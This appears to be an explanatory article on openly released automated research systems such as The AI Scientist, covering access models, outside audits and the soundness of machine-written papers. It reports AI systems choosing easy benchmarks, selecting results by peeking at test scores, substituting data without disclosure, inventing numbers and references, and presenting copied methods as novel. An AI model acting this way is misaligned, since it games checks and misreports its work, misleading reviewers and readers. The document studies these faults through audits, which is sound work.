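# Open release of automated research systems: benefits, misuse risks and the flood of machine-generated papers

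## What is an automated research system, and what does releasing one mean?

An automated research system is software in which language models carry out several stages of research and choose the steps within them. Language models are programs that write text and code in reply to instructions. Many of these systems produce a complete paper: a user types in a broad topic, and some hours later the software returns a formatted manuscript with experiments, figures and references. Most of the work so far concerns machine learning, because experiments in that field are computer programs and need no laboratory. Many developers put their systems' code online, where anyone can download, run and change it. This practice, called open release, lets other scientists inspect and build on the tools, but it also lets anyone produce papers cheaply and perhaps use the systems in more harmful ways.

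Machines that do research are older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces them back to expert systems of the 1960s and to Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, then chose experiments to distinguish between them and ran those experiments with laboratory equipment. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for machines that revise their hypotheses based on results, and he does not think a language model qualifies just because it can write a paper. The best-known current system is nonetheless called The AI Scientist. King discusses it under agentic systems, meaning software that plans and carries out multi-step research on a computer.

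### One system from topic to paper

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The earlier of its two versions starts from a small experiment that a human has already coded, while the later one writes its own starting code. This section mostly describes the later version, as Lu, Lu and colleagues presented it in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), a paper in the journal Nature.

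A run starts when the user names a subfield and a model writes short proposals, each with a problem, a method and an expected result. (In the earlier version, the model also grades its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.) The software then searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of academic papers, and discards proposals that are too close to existing work. It is unclear how strictly the software enforces this check. The blogger codepointer, who walked through the public code in *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, describes the search as compulsory, but the line codepointer quotes is a prompt instruction to search at least once, and models sometimes ignore such instructions.

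Experiments come next, and this stage uses most of the system's machinery. The software builds a tree in which each node holds one attempt, with a plan, a Python script, the results, the plots, and a label for whether it worked. A model writes the plan and the script, and the software runs the script for an hour at most. If the script crashes, the software marks the node as buggy and keeps the error message. If the script finishes, a second model that can process images checks the plots, and the software also marks the node as buggy if this model finds a problem such as a missing legend or a misleading axis. The software then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, it picks the working node that a model rates as most promising and tries to improve it.

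The tree grows in four stages, each with its own stopping rule:

1. Preliminary investigation, which ends once a basic prototype runs.
2. Hyperparameter tuning, which adjusts the settings that a programmer fixes before training starts. It ends when the training curves settle and the code has run on at least two datasets.
3. The research agenda itself, which continues until the computing budget runs out.
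4. Ablation studies, which remove or alter one component at a time to find out which ones mattered. These also run until the budget is gone.

Between stages, a model picks the best node, and the next stage builds on it. The software also reruns good experiments with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, so the paper can report an average and a spread. The default is three reruns, according to codepointer.

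Lu and colleagues show one of these trees, from a project on how to stop neural networks from relying on shortcuts, such as guessing a digit from its colour. At the root node, the system built a dataset of handwritten digits with that shortcut, to test whether slowing down the learning of some weights would help. At later nodes, it fixed a training crash, added datasets of faces and birds, and balanced the groups in the data. The ablations varied settings such as the length of the warm-up period. A graduate student might do similar work in the first weeks of a project.

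The software then writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template from its notes and plots. It searches Semantic Scholar again, for up to 20 rounds, to find papers to cite, and writes a justification for each. An image-reading model compares every figure with its caption. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of the Nature paper.

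Finally, an automated reviewer fills in the review form of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, five times. Another model call, in the role of area chair (the person who weighs the reviews at a real conference), then issues a decision to accept or reject the paper.

### Where a paper can go

The AI Scientist formats its papers for a conference, but a preprint server such as arXiv, which posts papers without peer review, might also take them. arXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic and has the form of a scholarly paper, but not whether its results are correct.

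A workshop is a small meeting attached to a conference, usually on a narrow theme, with its own organisers and reviewers. The reviewers judge the content, but they often accept early or partial work if it is worth discussing. Main conference papers are expected to be finished work, and in computer science they carry the prestige that journal papers have in other fields. At ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, the 2025 main programme accepted 32% of submissions, and the workshop that Sakana AI chose for its trial accepted 70%. Acceptance rates are a crude measure of standards because they also depend on who submits, but a gap this wide suggests that the workshop's standards were lower. Reviewers at both levels mostly work from the manuscript and seldom rerun the experiments.

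"Passed peer review" can mean different things. One paper by The AI Scientist scored high enough for a workshop, but *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the technical report on the later version, says that the system does not consistently reach even workshop level. The company Intology went further with its system Zochi. Its *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* announced a paper in the main proceedings of the leading conference on language processing. Scientific American reported, however, that human researchers verified the results before submission and dealt with the reviewers.

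### The scaffold and the underlying model

The AI Scientist is a scaffold around a separate language model. Its developers wrote the code that determines which step comes next, runs the experiments and stores the results, and the prompts that tell the model what to do at each step. The model, which usually belongs to another company, does the writing and coding.

Much of a scaffold is ordinary English. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the technical report on the first version, includes the prompts. One is an instruction to fill in a given section of the paper and to put a comment before each paragraph briefly describing its contents. The code around the prompts is also simple. By codepointer's account, the main program of the later version is about a dozen function calls in a row. By default it uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the experiments and three OpenAI models for plotting, writing,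 citations and review, and a user can change any of them at the command line. Lu and colleagues used other models for the version in Nature, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4 to write the experiment code and OpenAI's o3 to propose the ideas.

Publishing the scaffold therefore does not publish the model. Someone who downloads The AI Scientist gets Python files and prompts. To run it with the default settings, they also need accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic. They pay for every call, and those companies can refuse a request, close an account or retire a model. Sakana AI could not have released Claude, which belongs to Anthropic. Relying on closed models also makes the results harder to check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that a system built on an undisclosed model inherits that model's opacity, however much of the system's own code is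 public.

The other consequence is that a released scaffold can improve while its code stays the same. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a series of models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and the scores of the resulting papers rose with the model's release date. The scores came from their own automated reviewer, and the date accounted for only about half of the variation, so the exact slope is unreliable, though the upward trend is plausible. An assessment of a scaffold at release therefore covers only what it can do with the models available at the time.

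### Degrees of openness

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse for what developers actually do. The table sets out six common arrangements.

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| A paper alone | Read how the system works, and try to rebuild it | Every use of the original system |
| A hosted service | Run the system on the developer's machines, usually for a fee | The code, the logs, and the power to stop a user |
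| Managed access | The same, if the developer approves them and they accept its conditions | The same, and who gets in at all |
| Code | Run and change the scaffold, with an underlying model from elsewhere | Nothing, once copies exist |
| Code with workflow records | Also retrace how a particular paper came about | Nothing, once copies exist |
| Open weights | Run the underlying model itself without its maker's supervision | Nothing, once copies exist |

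These options do not quite run in order from least to most open. Managed access lets in fewer people than a hosted service does. Workflow records, meaning the code, logs, seeds and list of all attempts behind a paper, let a sceptical reader check far more but add little to what a user can do with a system. Open weights are a property of the underlying model, so the decision to release them generally lies with a different company. Only the combination of a public scaffold and an open-weight model leaves nobody able to cut a user off. This combination was possible from the start. In its launch announcement, Sakana AI reported trying the open models DeepSeek and Llama-3 with the first version of its system and listed lower cost and guaranteed availability among their advantages, although Claude Sonnet wrote better papers at the time.

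Both versions of The AI Scientist sit near the open end of the table. In August 2024 Sakana AI published the first version as a paper with its code and full experimental results, and put the cost at about $15 per paper. The second version followed in April 2025, roughly a month after the company announced the workshop result. That week the blogger lovkush, who had been experimenting with the first version, went through the new code. In *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, lovkush objected that the prompt for generating ideas still asked for proposals that could start from a supplied codebase, although the report said the system no longer relied on templates written by humans. lovkush described the review as a quick skim and granted that the supplied code was now far more generic. The post also pointed out a note in the code repository that the second version does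 not necessarily write better papers than the first, and fails more often because it explores more freely. The announcement and the report had left this out.

The Nature paper appeared online on 25 March 2026. It reported new measurements, but for the code Sakana AI pointed readers to the two existing repositories. Both versions were already public when Nature received the manuscript in July 2025, so the journal's review came too late to inform the decision to release the code.

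### Systems that stay on their makers' machines

Other developers release less. Google has kept its Co-Scientist under managed access from the beginning, starting with a group of trusted testers. The system uses several copies of the Gemini model to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament, then produces a research proposal for a human to take up. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced a version for individual researchers, who register their interest and wait for access. The same announcement describes tests for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work, after which the team built classifiers to flag unethical research goals. Such filters only work while the software stays on Google's servers, since anyone with a copy of the code could delete them.

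*Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) describes a second Google system, which writes scientific code and searches through thousands of variants for the one that scores best on a given measure. Google let scientists try a product built on it through another trusted tester programme.

The company Edison Scientific launched Kosmos in November 2025 as a hosted service at $200 a run, with some free use for academics (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025, *Kosmos*). Six months later it rebuilt Kosmos for drug developers, and Rodriques (2026), in *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, asked users to apply for access to the new version, while the old one stayed up for a limited time. He gave computing capacity, not safety, as the reason. An application form is therefore weak evidence that a developer is worried about misuse. Kosmos also shows that a developer can share records of a system's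 work without releasing the system's code. On a platform that Edison runs, users can trace each conclusion in a report to the lines of analysis code or the passages in the literature behind it.

### How much developers release

To count autonomous research systems, Ding and colleagues searched arXiv, Semantic Scholar and two archives of conference papers for work from 2023 to June 2026, and added a few older or related systems by hand for contrast. After removing duplicates they had 125 records, of which 35 met their definition of an autonomous research system. They read 26 of those in full, and 24 were systems that one could in principle run.

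| What the developers disclose | Systems, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the results they report | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| Any method for checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

Outsiders can usually get the software but usually cannot retrace the run that produced a given paper. The finding about retracing runs barely changes if the five chemistry and materials science systems are left out, since 8 of the remaining 19 release seeds or traces.

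The share among all existing systems is probably lower than 83%, because a search of paper archives misses companies that announce closed products in blog posts rather than papers. The definition is also broad and includes programs that automate a single stage, such as reviewing. Ding and colleagues recorded whether code was available but did not test whether it ran.

Ding and colleagues did a limited check of their labels by having a second coder label ten of the systems. The two coders agreed on 90% of the labels for released material, but on only 60% for novelty checks, 60% for how results were selected, and 50% for how autonomous a system was. The second coder saw only abstracts, which Ding and colleagues note rarely mention such things, so the low figures are hard to interpret and the 90% is a little surprising. The counts of code, seeds and traces still seem the most reliable part of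 the survey, because recording whether something is present takes less judgement.

The AI Scientist does well by this standard. Ding and colleagues report that the first version was released with code, prompts, seeds and traces, and the second with all of these except seeds. That gap may be smaller than it looks, because the code that codepointer quotes uses 0, 1 and 2 as the seeds for the reruns.

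## What does research gain when the code is public?

Developers who publish their systems mostly talk about access and speed. Sakana AI launched the first version of The AI Scientist by citing its low cost per paper and its potential "to democratize research and significantly accelerate scientific progress". Jeff Clune, who worked on the system at the University of British Columbia, hopes for whole communities of AI agents that build on their own earlier discoveries (UBC Computer Science, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026). Other developers have a narrower aim. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) released an open-source system called pAI/MSc and say they want to reduce the human steering needed to turn a given hypothesis into a draft manuscript, not to automate the process fully.

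Most of these hopes about what the systems will do for science could come true with the code kept private. Letting outsiders test the system is the benefit that depends most directly on public code, and it has the best evidence.

### Testing the developer's claims

A skim of the repository was enough for lovkush to question Sakana AI's claim about templates. Running the software takes longer, but it can show how often experiments fail. *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025) reported that three of eight generated experiments failed.

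The most careful outside test is an audit by Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah. They examined two open-source systems: the later version of The AI Scientist, and Agent Laboratory, which also goes from a literature review through experiments to a written report. They looked for four faults that can make a paper look better than the research behind it. In every test the systems worked on an invented task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a fixed rule. The auditors had made the data themselves, so they knew what an honest result should look like.

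The auditors first tested how the systems chose benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods. Testing a method only on easy datasets can make it look better than it is. The auditors offered 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, listed the best known score on each, and had each system plan a project 1,000 times. About a third of The AI Scientist's plans named a dataset, and 47% of those choices came from the easiest level. When the auditors removed the scores from the instructions, the figure fell to 18%, close to what an even spread would give, so the system had been favouring datasets with high known scores. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, whatever order the auditors had put them in.

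The next test checked for data leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches a program while it is still learning. The auditors mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples at random, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that it had seen the wrong labels in advance. The auditors found no leakage in 20 runs of each system. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the audit, Kasirzadeh says that the systems did peek at test data, but the written results do not support this.

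In the same test, both systems also substituted data without always disclosing it. The AI Scientist reported accuracies of 97% or more, far above the ceiling, in four runs where it had used a smaller sample of the data or generated its own. The finished papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and disclosed neither.

To test whether the systems misused metrics, the auditors defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many different colours. They mislabelled test examples so that one measure came out lower, and recorded which measure each system reported in 40 runs. Neither system cheated by favouring the more flattering number. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure whenever the instructions listed it first, even when it was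 lower. The AI Scientist reported both measures in 22 runs, but in 16 it carelessly departed from the instructions, reporting neither and substituting something else, such as the training loss.

The clearest fault was selecting results after the fact. Researchers normally hold back a test set for one final check. If they try many methods and report whichever does best on the test set, part of the winning score is luck. To test for this, the auditors took five candidate experiments from a project and ranked them by their training and validation scores, which researchers may legitimately use to choose between methods. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score and the worst had the best, and ran the system's own selection step on the altered set. They ran 200 such trials per system, and another 200 with the original scores.

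| Candidate selected | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Reversing the test scores made The AI Scientist go from never picking the worst candidate to picking it about half the time, so its selection depended at least partly on those scores.

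No one could probably run this last test on a hosted service without the company's help, because the auditors needed access to a component in the middle of the system to feed it doctored results. The code also made the benchmark test affordable, because they could stop Agent Laboratory once it had chosen its datasets and skip the expensive experiments.

Even with public code, the auditors could not fully match the original setup. Anthropic had deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the default model for writing The AI Scientist's experiment code, in August 2025, so they used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. Their results describe two scaffolds with the models of that year. A newer model might give less weight to test scores, but the scaffold would still show it those scores. Because the code is public, anyone can change it to hide the scores and see whether the selection improves.

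A company could also give a few auditors access to its code without publishing it. They could run the same tests, but the company would choose the auditors and possibly limit what they could report.

### Why code alone is not enough

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah then tested whether a reviewer could spot these faults in a finished paper. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half with the fault and half without. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the real output, so they planted them by hand and altered the code and logs to match. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, told which fault to look for, then judged every project twice, once with only the paper and once with the paper, the logs and the code that the system had written for that project.

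| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Clean projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless to this reviewer. Human specialists might do better, but some of the information is not in the manuscript. If a system ran 40 experiments and wrote up only the luckiest, the paper would not show the other 39.

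The improvement to 74% is large, but a conference still could not safely use the automated reviewer to reject papers. If one paper in ten had a fault, then at the overall rates in this test, the reviewer would catch about 8 of the 10 faulty papers in every hundred and also flag 27 of the 90 clean ones. About three-quarters of the flagged papers would therefore be clean. The test also gave the reviewer an advantage by specifying which fault to look for.

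In this experiment, "code" means the scripts that a system wrote for one project. The released scaffold can show how the system tends to behave, but only the workflow records show what happened in the run behind a particular paper. The experiment supplied logs and project code together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, but they probably help detect different faults. A reader can spot leakage in a script that mixes test data into the training data. To spot selection after the fact, the reader can check the list of attempts, since the final script may contain no trace of the discarded ones. The difference matters because, as Ding and colleagues found, most systems come with code but only a minority come with seeds or traces.

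Released project code is not always enough even to reproduce the original numbers. *ReproBridge* (2026) had Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, try to reproduce 1,029 outcomes from machine learning research. With the code as released, it succeeded on 76.5% or 81.0% of them, depending on which of two AI auditors judged whether the matching numbers were valid. With versions of the code refined for reproduction, it succeeded on 93.5% according to either auditor. Public code is more useful now that a model can do most of the rerunning, which few people ever had the patience for. But rerunning code mainly catches results that do not come out the same way twice. If a system picked its best result by looking at the test scores, an exact rerun will reproduce the inflated number.

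Reading the code for errors is harder. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an automated auditor read solutions to scientific programming problems without any tests to run. In one version of the experiment, over eight readings, it flagged 87.7% of the defective solutions and also 68.7% of the correct ones. It wrongly flagged some correct solutions because they were code for one step and did not solve the whole problem. Two raters examined the defects that two different models had missed in every reading, and judged that in most cases the written description did not make clear what the code was supposed to do. A log of the system's plans might have made this clear.

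People still have a role in checking whether research is reproducible. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared teams doing this for quantitative social science. Teams led by AI did worse than people assisted by AI, who did no better than people working without it.

### Cheap tools for researchers without large budgets

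The low price seems to make a strong case for access. Sakana AI put the cost at about $15 a paper, and *AI Scientist in Practice* reports only around $9. A doctoral student could afford that, and could also change the code to suit an unusual question, which a hosted service may not allow.

However, a rich laboratory will get better papers than a poor one from the same public scaffold. Lu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the computing power used on a paper and its quality, as scored by their automated reviewer. The system improved when it could run more experiments in its search tree. A poor laboratory may also lack the necessary equipment. *Sakana AI Scientist (v1)* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of research systems, notes that the first version needs Linux and an Nvidia graphics processor.

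The price per paper also leaves out people's time. For their workshop trial, Lu and colleagues picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage and checked that the code ran and implemented the idea. They point out that the system would have produced the chosen papers without this filtering, but among many others and at a higher total cost. Somebody would still have to find the good papers, and a researcher who cannot afford much computing may also have little time to do so.

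Free or subsidised use of a hosted system, like the free Kosmos runs for academics, would meet some of the same need. To show that public code democratises research, we would need to know who runs it, where they work, and whether they finish better work than they would without it, none of which can be learned from the cost per paper.

### Building on released systems

In principle, anyone can improve a public system. The same catalogue entry lists the first version of The AI Scientist as having more than 13,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and calls it a basis for follow-up systems. Stars are bookmarks, which show that people noticed the project but not that they ran it. The entry also lists the licence as non-standard and advises readers to verify the terms before reusing the code, so there may be limits on building on it even though it is public.

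The best-documented successor comes from the same team. In its announcement of the Nature paper, Sakana AI correctly describes the work as building on its earlier open-source releases, but a team can build on its own code without publishing it. In the outside uses that are easiest to confirm, codepointer explained the code, lovkush checked a claim against it, and Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah ran experiments on it. So far, there is clearer evidence that outsiders have studied the released systems than that they have built on them to make discoveries.

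Researchers may also need ready-made scaffolds less than they did in 2024. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, and tested on four research ideas. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research by AI systems. The success rate was poor, but the experiment shows that a team can assemble a complete pipeline from general tools. As those tools improve, published scaffolds will probably save less time.

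Evidence that a research system is useful doesn't show that releasing it is useful, though the two are often confused. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, describe a demonstration in which Denario, a system that some of them developed, identified hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity mathematically well-behaved. This result is evidence of Denario's usefulness, and it would be just as impressive if nobody else had the code.

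Jimenez and colleagues also argue that the variety of methods declines when many groups query the same models. Shared scaffolds could reduce it further, since thousands of users would start from the same prompts and rules for choosing experiments. Public code at least lets users change those defaults, though nobody knows how many do.

### Samples for conferences and journals

Reviewers will have to judge machine-generated papers, and a released system lets them see as many examples as they want. More usefully, it produces papers of known origin with complete records. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah relied on this when they assembled their 200 projects per fault. Without public systems, they would have had to collect suspicious manuscripts and guess where they came from. Sakana AI also keeps papers generated by both versions of its system online beside the code.

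Some experiments of this kind don't need public code if the developer is willing to take part. In the ICLR workshop trial, the reviewers of 43 papers knew that some were machine-generated, but not which ones. Lu and colleagues needed the organisers' permission to run the trial, but they could have kept the code private.

Samples also go out of date, because the papers will look different if a user rewrites the prompts or switches to another model. A detector trained on The AI Scientist's default output would mainly catch people who had not tried to hide anything. The audit suggests that venues would learn more by using released systems to practise reading logs, because the faults it found do not depend on prose style. However, the audit was a research exercise and does not show that any conference has done this.

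### Keeping the capability out of a few hands

The remaining argument for public code is that it limits the power of private companies. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes how quickly private money has entered the field. Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars for robotic laboratories, and Periodic Labs started with $300 million for materials discovery. Academic groups cannot match this, and the roadmap adds that several of the best-funded projects have published little peer-reviewed validation. If all capable systems belonged to such companies, other scientists would have to take their claims largely on trust. Scientists can examine public systems and compare them with the private ones.

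But the scaffold costs little compared with the robots, computers and staff that half a billion dollars can buy, and releasing code doesn't provide any of those. When people run a public scaffold on closed models, they also bring those models' owners more business, which they can avoid by using an open-weight model. Public code therefore does more to spread knowledge of how the systems work than to help others compete with the systems' richest owners.

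Ferreira da Silva and colleagues mainly ask companies for open interfaces, records of where data and results came from, and verification to the same standard as public laboratories, rather than for open code. A company could provide all of this and still keep its scaffold private. Edison's traceable Kosmos reports are a small step toward meeting these requests.

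## How sound are the papers these systems produce?

Most readers of a machine-generated paper will see only the manuscript, not the scaffold or logs behind it. Outsiders have been testing such manuscripts since early 2025. The first ones often came from broken experiments and contained invented numbers. By 2026 the systems could run experiments competently, but they still produced weak research on open-ended questions. Several of their best-known successes were outputs that people had selected as the best. AI has done much better in mathematics, where software can check a proof.

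### The first AI Scientist

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first version of The AI Scientist, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked it to cut the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Baumgart, a third-year undergraduate, wrote the starting code, which trained a simple algorithm on a standard set of film ratings. The team also supplied two example ideas, and the software generated ten more.

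Five of the twelve experiments failed because the software could not fix its own coding errors. All five came from the ten ideas that the software had proposed itself, and the team's two ideas both ran. The other seven experiments led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

One of the papers was about e-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation tests a model by splitting the data into parts and holding out each part in turn, and the e-fold version saves energy by using only as many parts as it needs. The software's plan was to try two, three, four and five parts, but its code always used two and never reran the standard method for comparison. The paper made the e-fold version look more accurate than the standard one. Beel and colleagues say this is impossible, because the e-fold version is designed to save energy and can at best match the standard accuracy. Another paper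 called its algorithm energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up.

The software also labelled all twelve ideas as novel, including the two the team had supplied and knew were not new. Its papers cited a median of five works, and only five of the 34 references were from 2020 or later. Some sections still contained placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of a student rushing an assignment, and thought it might pass a university course if the instructor did not look at the code. The seven papers cost $42 in model fees, and each took about three and a half hours of human work.

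This small test used one dataset, one template and a model from May 2024. Its failure rate is weak evidence about current systems but a useful baseline for the later tests.

### Ideas that were not new

In the same month, *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) looked more closely at the novelty of machine-written research proposals. An earlier study by Si and colleagues had found that experts rated such proposals as more novel than human ones, but those experts had no particular reason to suspect copying. Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts in language processing to presume plagiarism and search for the source.

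The experts examined 50 machine-generated documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated with Si and colleagues' code, on topics from the experts' own specialities. Four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were example papers from the first version of The AI Scientist.

| Score | Meaning | Documents, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point for point | 9 |
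| 4 | Much of the method is a mixture of two or three earlier papers | 9 |
| 3 | Decent similarity to earlier work, but no exact match | 16 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and checked these cases with the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied. The researchers confirmed 12 of the 18 cases, or 24% of all the documents. Gupta and Pruthi could not verify the other six, where some of the researchers could not be reached. Three of the ten AI Scientist papers were among the confirmed cases, although Sakana AI had presented them as examples of what its system could do.

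The documents did not credit their sources, and the systems' built-in novelty checks missed the copying. The check in Si and colleagues' software compares each proposal with the ten most similar papers it can find and discards only about 1% of proposals.

All 50 documents in the study were machine-generated, so we don't know how many human proposals would score 4 or 5 if experts examined them with the same suspicion. People also reinvent old methods without knowing it. On the other hand, the experts had limited time to search, and Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is probably higher than the one they found. "Plagiarism" may be a misleading word for software that has no clear intention to copy, but the paper still presents somebody else's method as new, in different wording, so an ordinary reviewer has little chance of recognising it.

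### The workshop trial

Sakana AI and its university partners next tested the later version of their system with real reviewers at the ICLR 2025 workshop. The workshop called for papers on the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked, and the team gave the system that topic. People chose three of the resulting papers to submit but did not edit the text.

One of the three papers received scores of 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of the 43 submissions. The paper reported a negative result about a training method intended to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

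The workshop never formally accepted the paper, because the team had agreed in advance to withdraw it and the organisers did not make the final decision that normally follows the reviewers' scores. Sakana AI conceded in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could in theory have rejected it. Lu and colleagues later reported that the organisers thought acceptance was very likely.

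The team also reviewed the three papers as if for the main ICLR conference and judged that none was good enough, though they thought one met the workshop's standard. They found mistakes, including a citation that credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 work by Goodfellow, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had published it in 1997. Lu and colleagues list more serious faults for the system in general, including underdeveloped ideas, code that implements the main idea incorrectly, and a lack of methodological rigour.

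The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so one success from three hand-picked papers is not very impressive, although three papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. The trial still shows that by early 2025 a system could write a paper that passed for an ordinary workshop submission, which is more than Beel and colleagues had seen from the first version.

Another company soon reported a higher acceptance rate. *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically* (Buntz, 2025) relays the company's statement that ICLR workshops accepted three of the four papers it submitted from its system, Carl, and that these papers also passed the organisers' final decision. However, workshops differ in their standards. Sakana AI said that another group, which it did not name, had submitted partly machine-written papers to a track called Tiny Papers. The track, which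 aims to be inclusive, accepted them although the reviewers on average recommended rejection.

### A conference for machine authors

In October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference where every paper had to have an AI as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers handled the 315 submissions. They rejected 62 as incomplete, without review. Three language models scored the remaining 253, and a human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6. The programme committee accepted 48.

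Human experts therefore read less than a third of the complete papers, and only those that automated reviewers had already rated well. Even these papers did not always impress the experts. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, said in Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025) that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She added that technical skill can hide poor scientific judgement.

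The AI systems also made plain errors. The organisers ran a program that searched the web for every reference in the papers. It found no problem in 111 papers (44%) and flagged at least one possibly invented reference in each of the others. Some of the flagged works may exist, since the program flagged anything it could not find. Min Min Fong, an economist who had used AI to study car towing in San Francisco, told Science News that the AI kept giving the wrong date for a change in the city's rules. She noticed only because she checked the original source.

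One of the conference's three top papers began as a suggestion from ChatGPT. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, described her company's problems to ChatGPT and asked it for paper ideas. One of its suggestions was a simulated job market with AI agents as participants, which became the paper.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that accepted papers involved more human guidance than rejected ones. By their authors' estimates, AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. That is about 7 accepted papers, when we would expect about 11 if acceptance were unrelated to human involvement, so chance could easily explain the gap. AI did most of the work at every stage in nearly equal shares of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%). These figures are weak evidence that human guidance improves papers, though it may well do so.

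The conference is also weaker evidence about released research systems than its name suggests. Only 16.7% of the accepted papers used a specialised research agent. Most authors used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and decided themselves what to keep.

### Six days on an unpublished question

By the summer of 2026, coding errors were no longer the main problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. Human researchers who had written the submissions then graded what the agents wrote. The agents therefore could not look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

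One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about building a detector that warns when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a prediction model was given. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for graphics processors.

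| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments with no human help except a fix for one bug in OpenClaw. Most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled those the human authors had started with.

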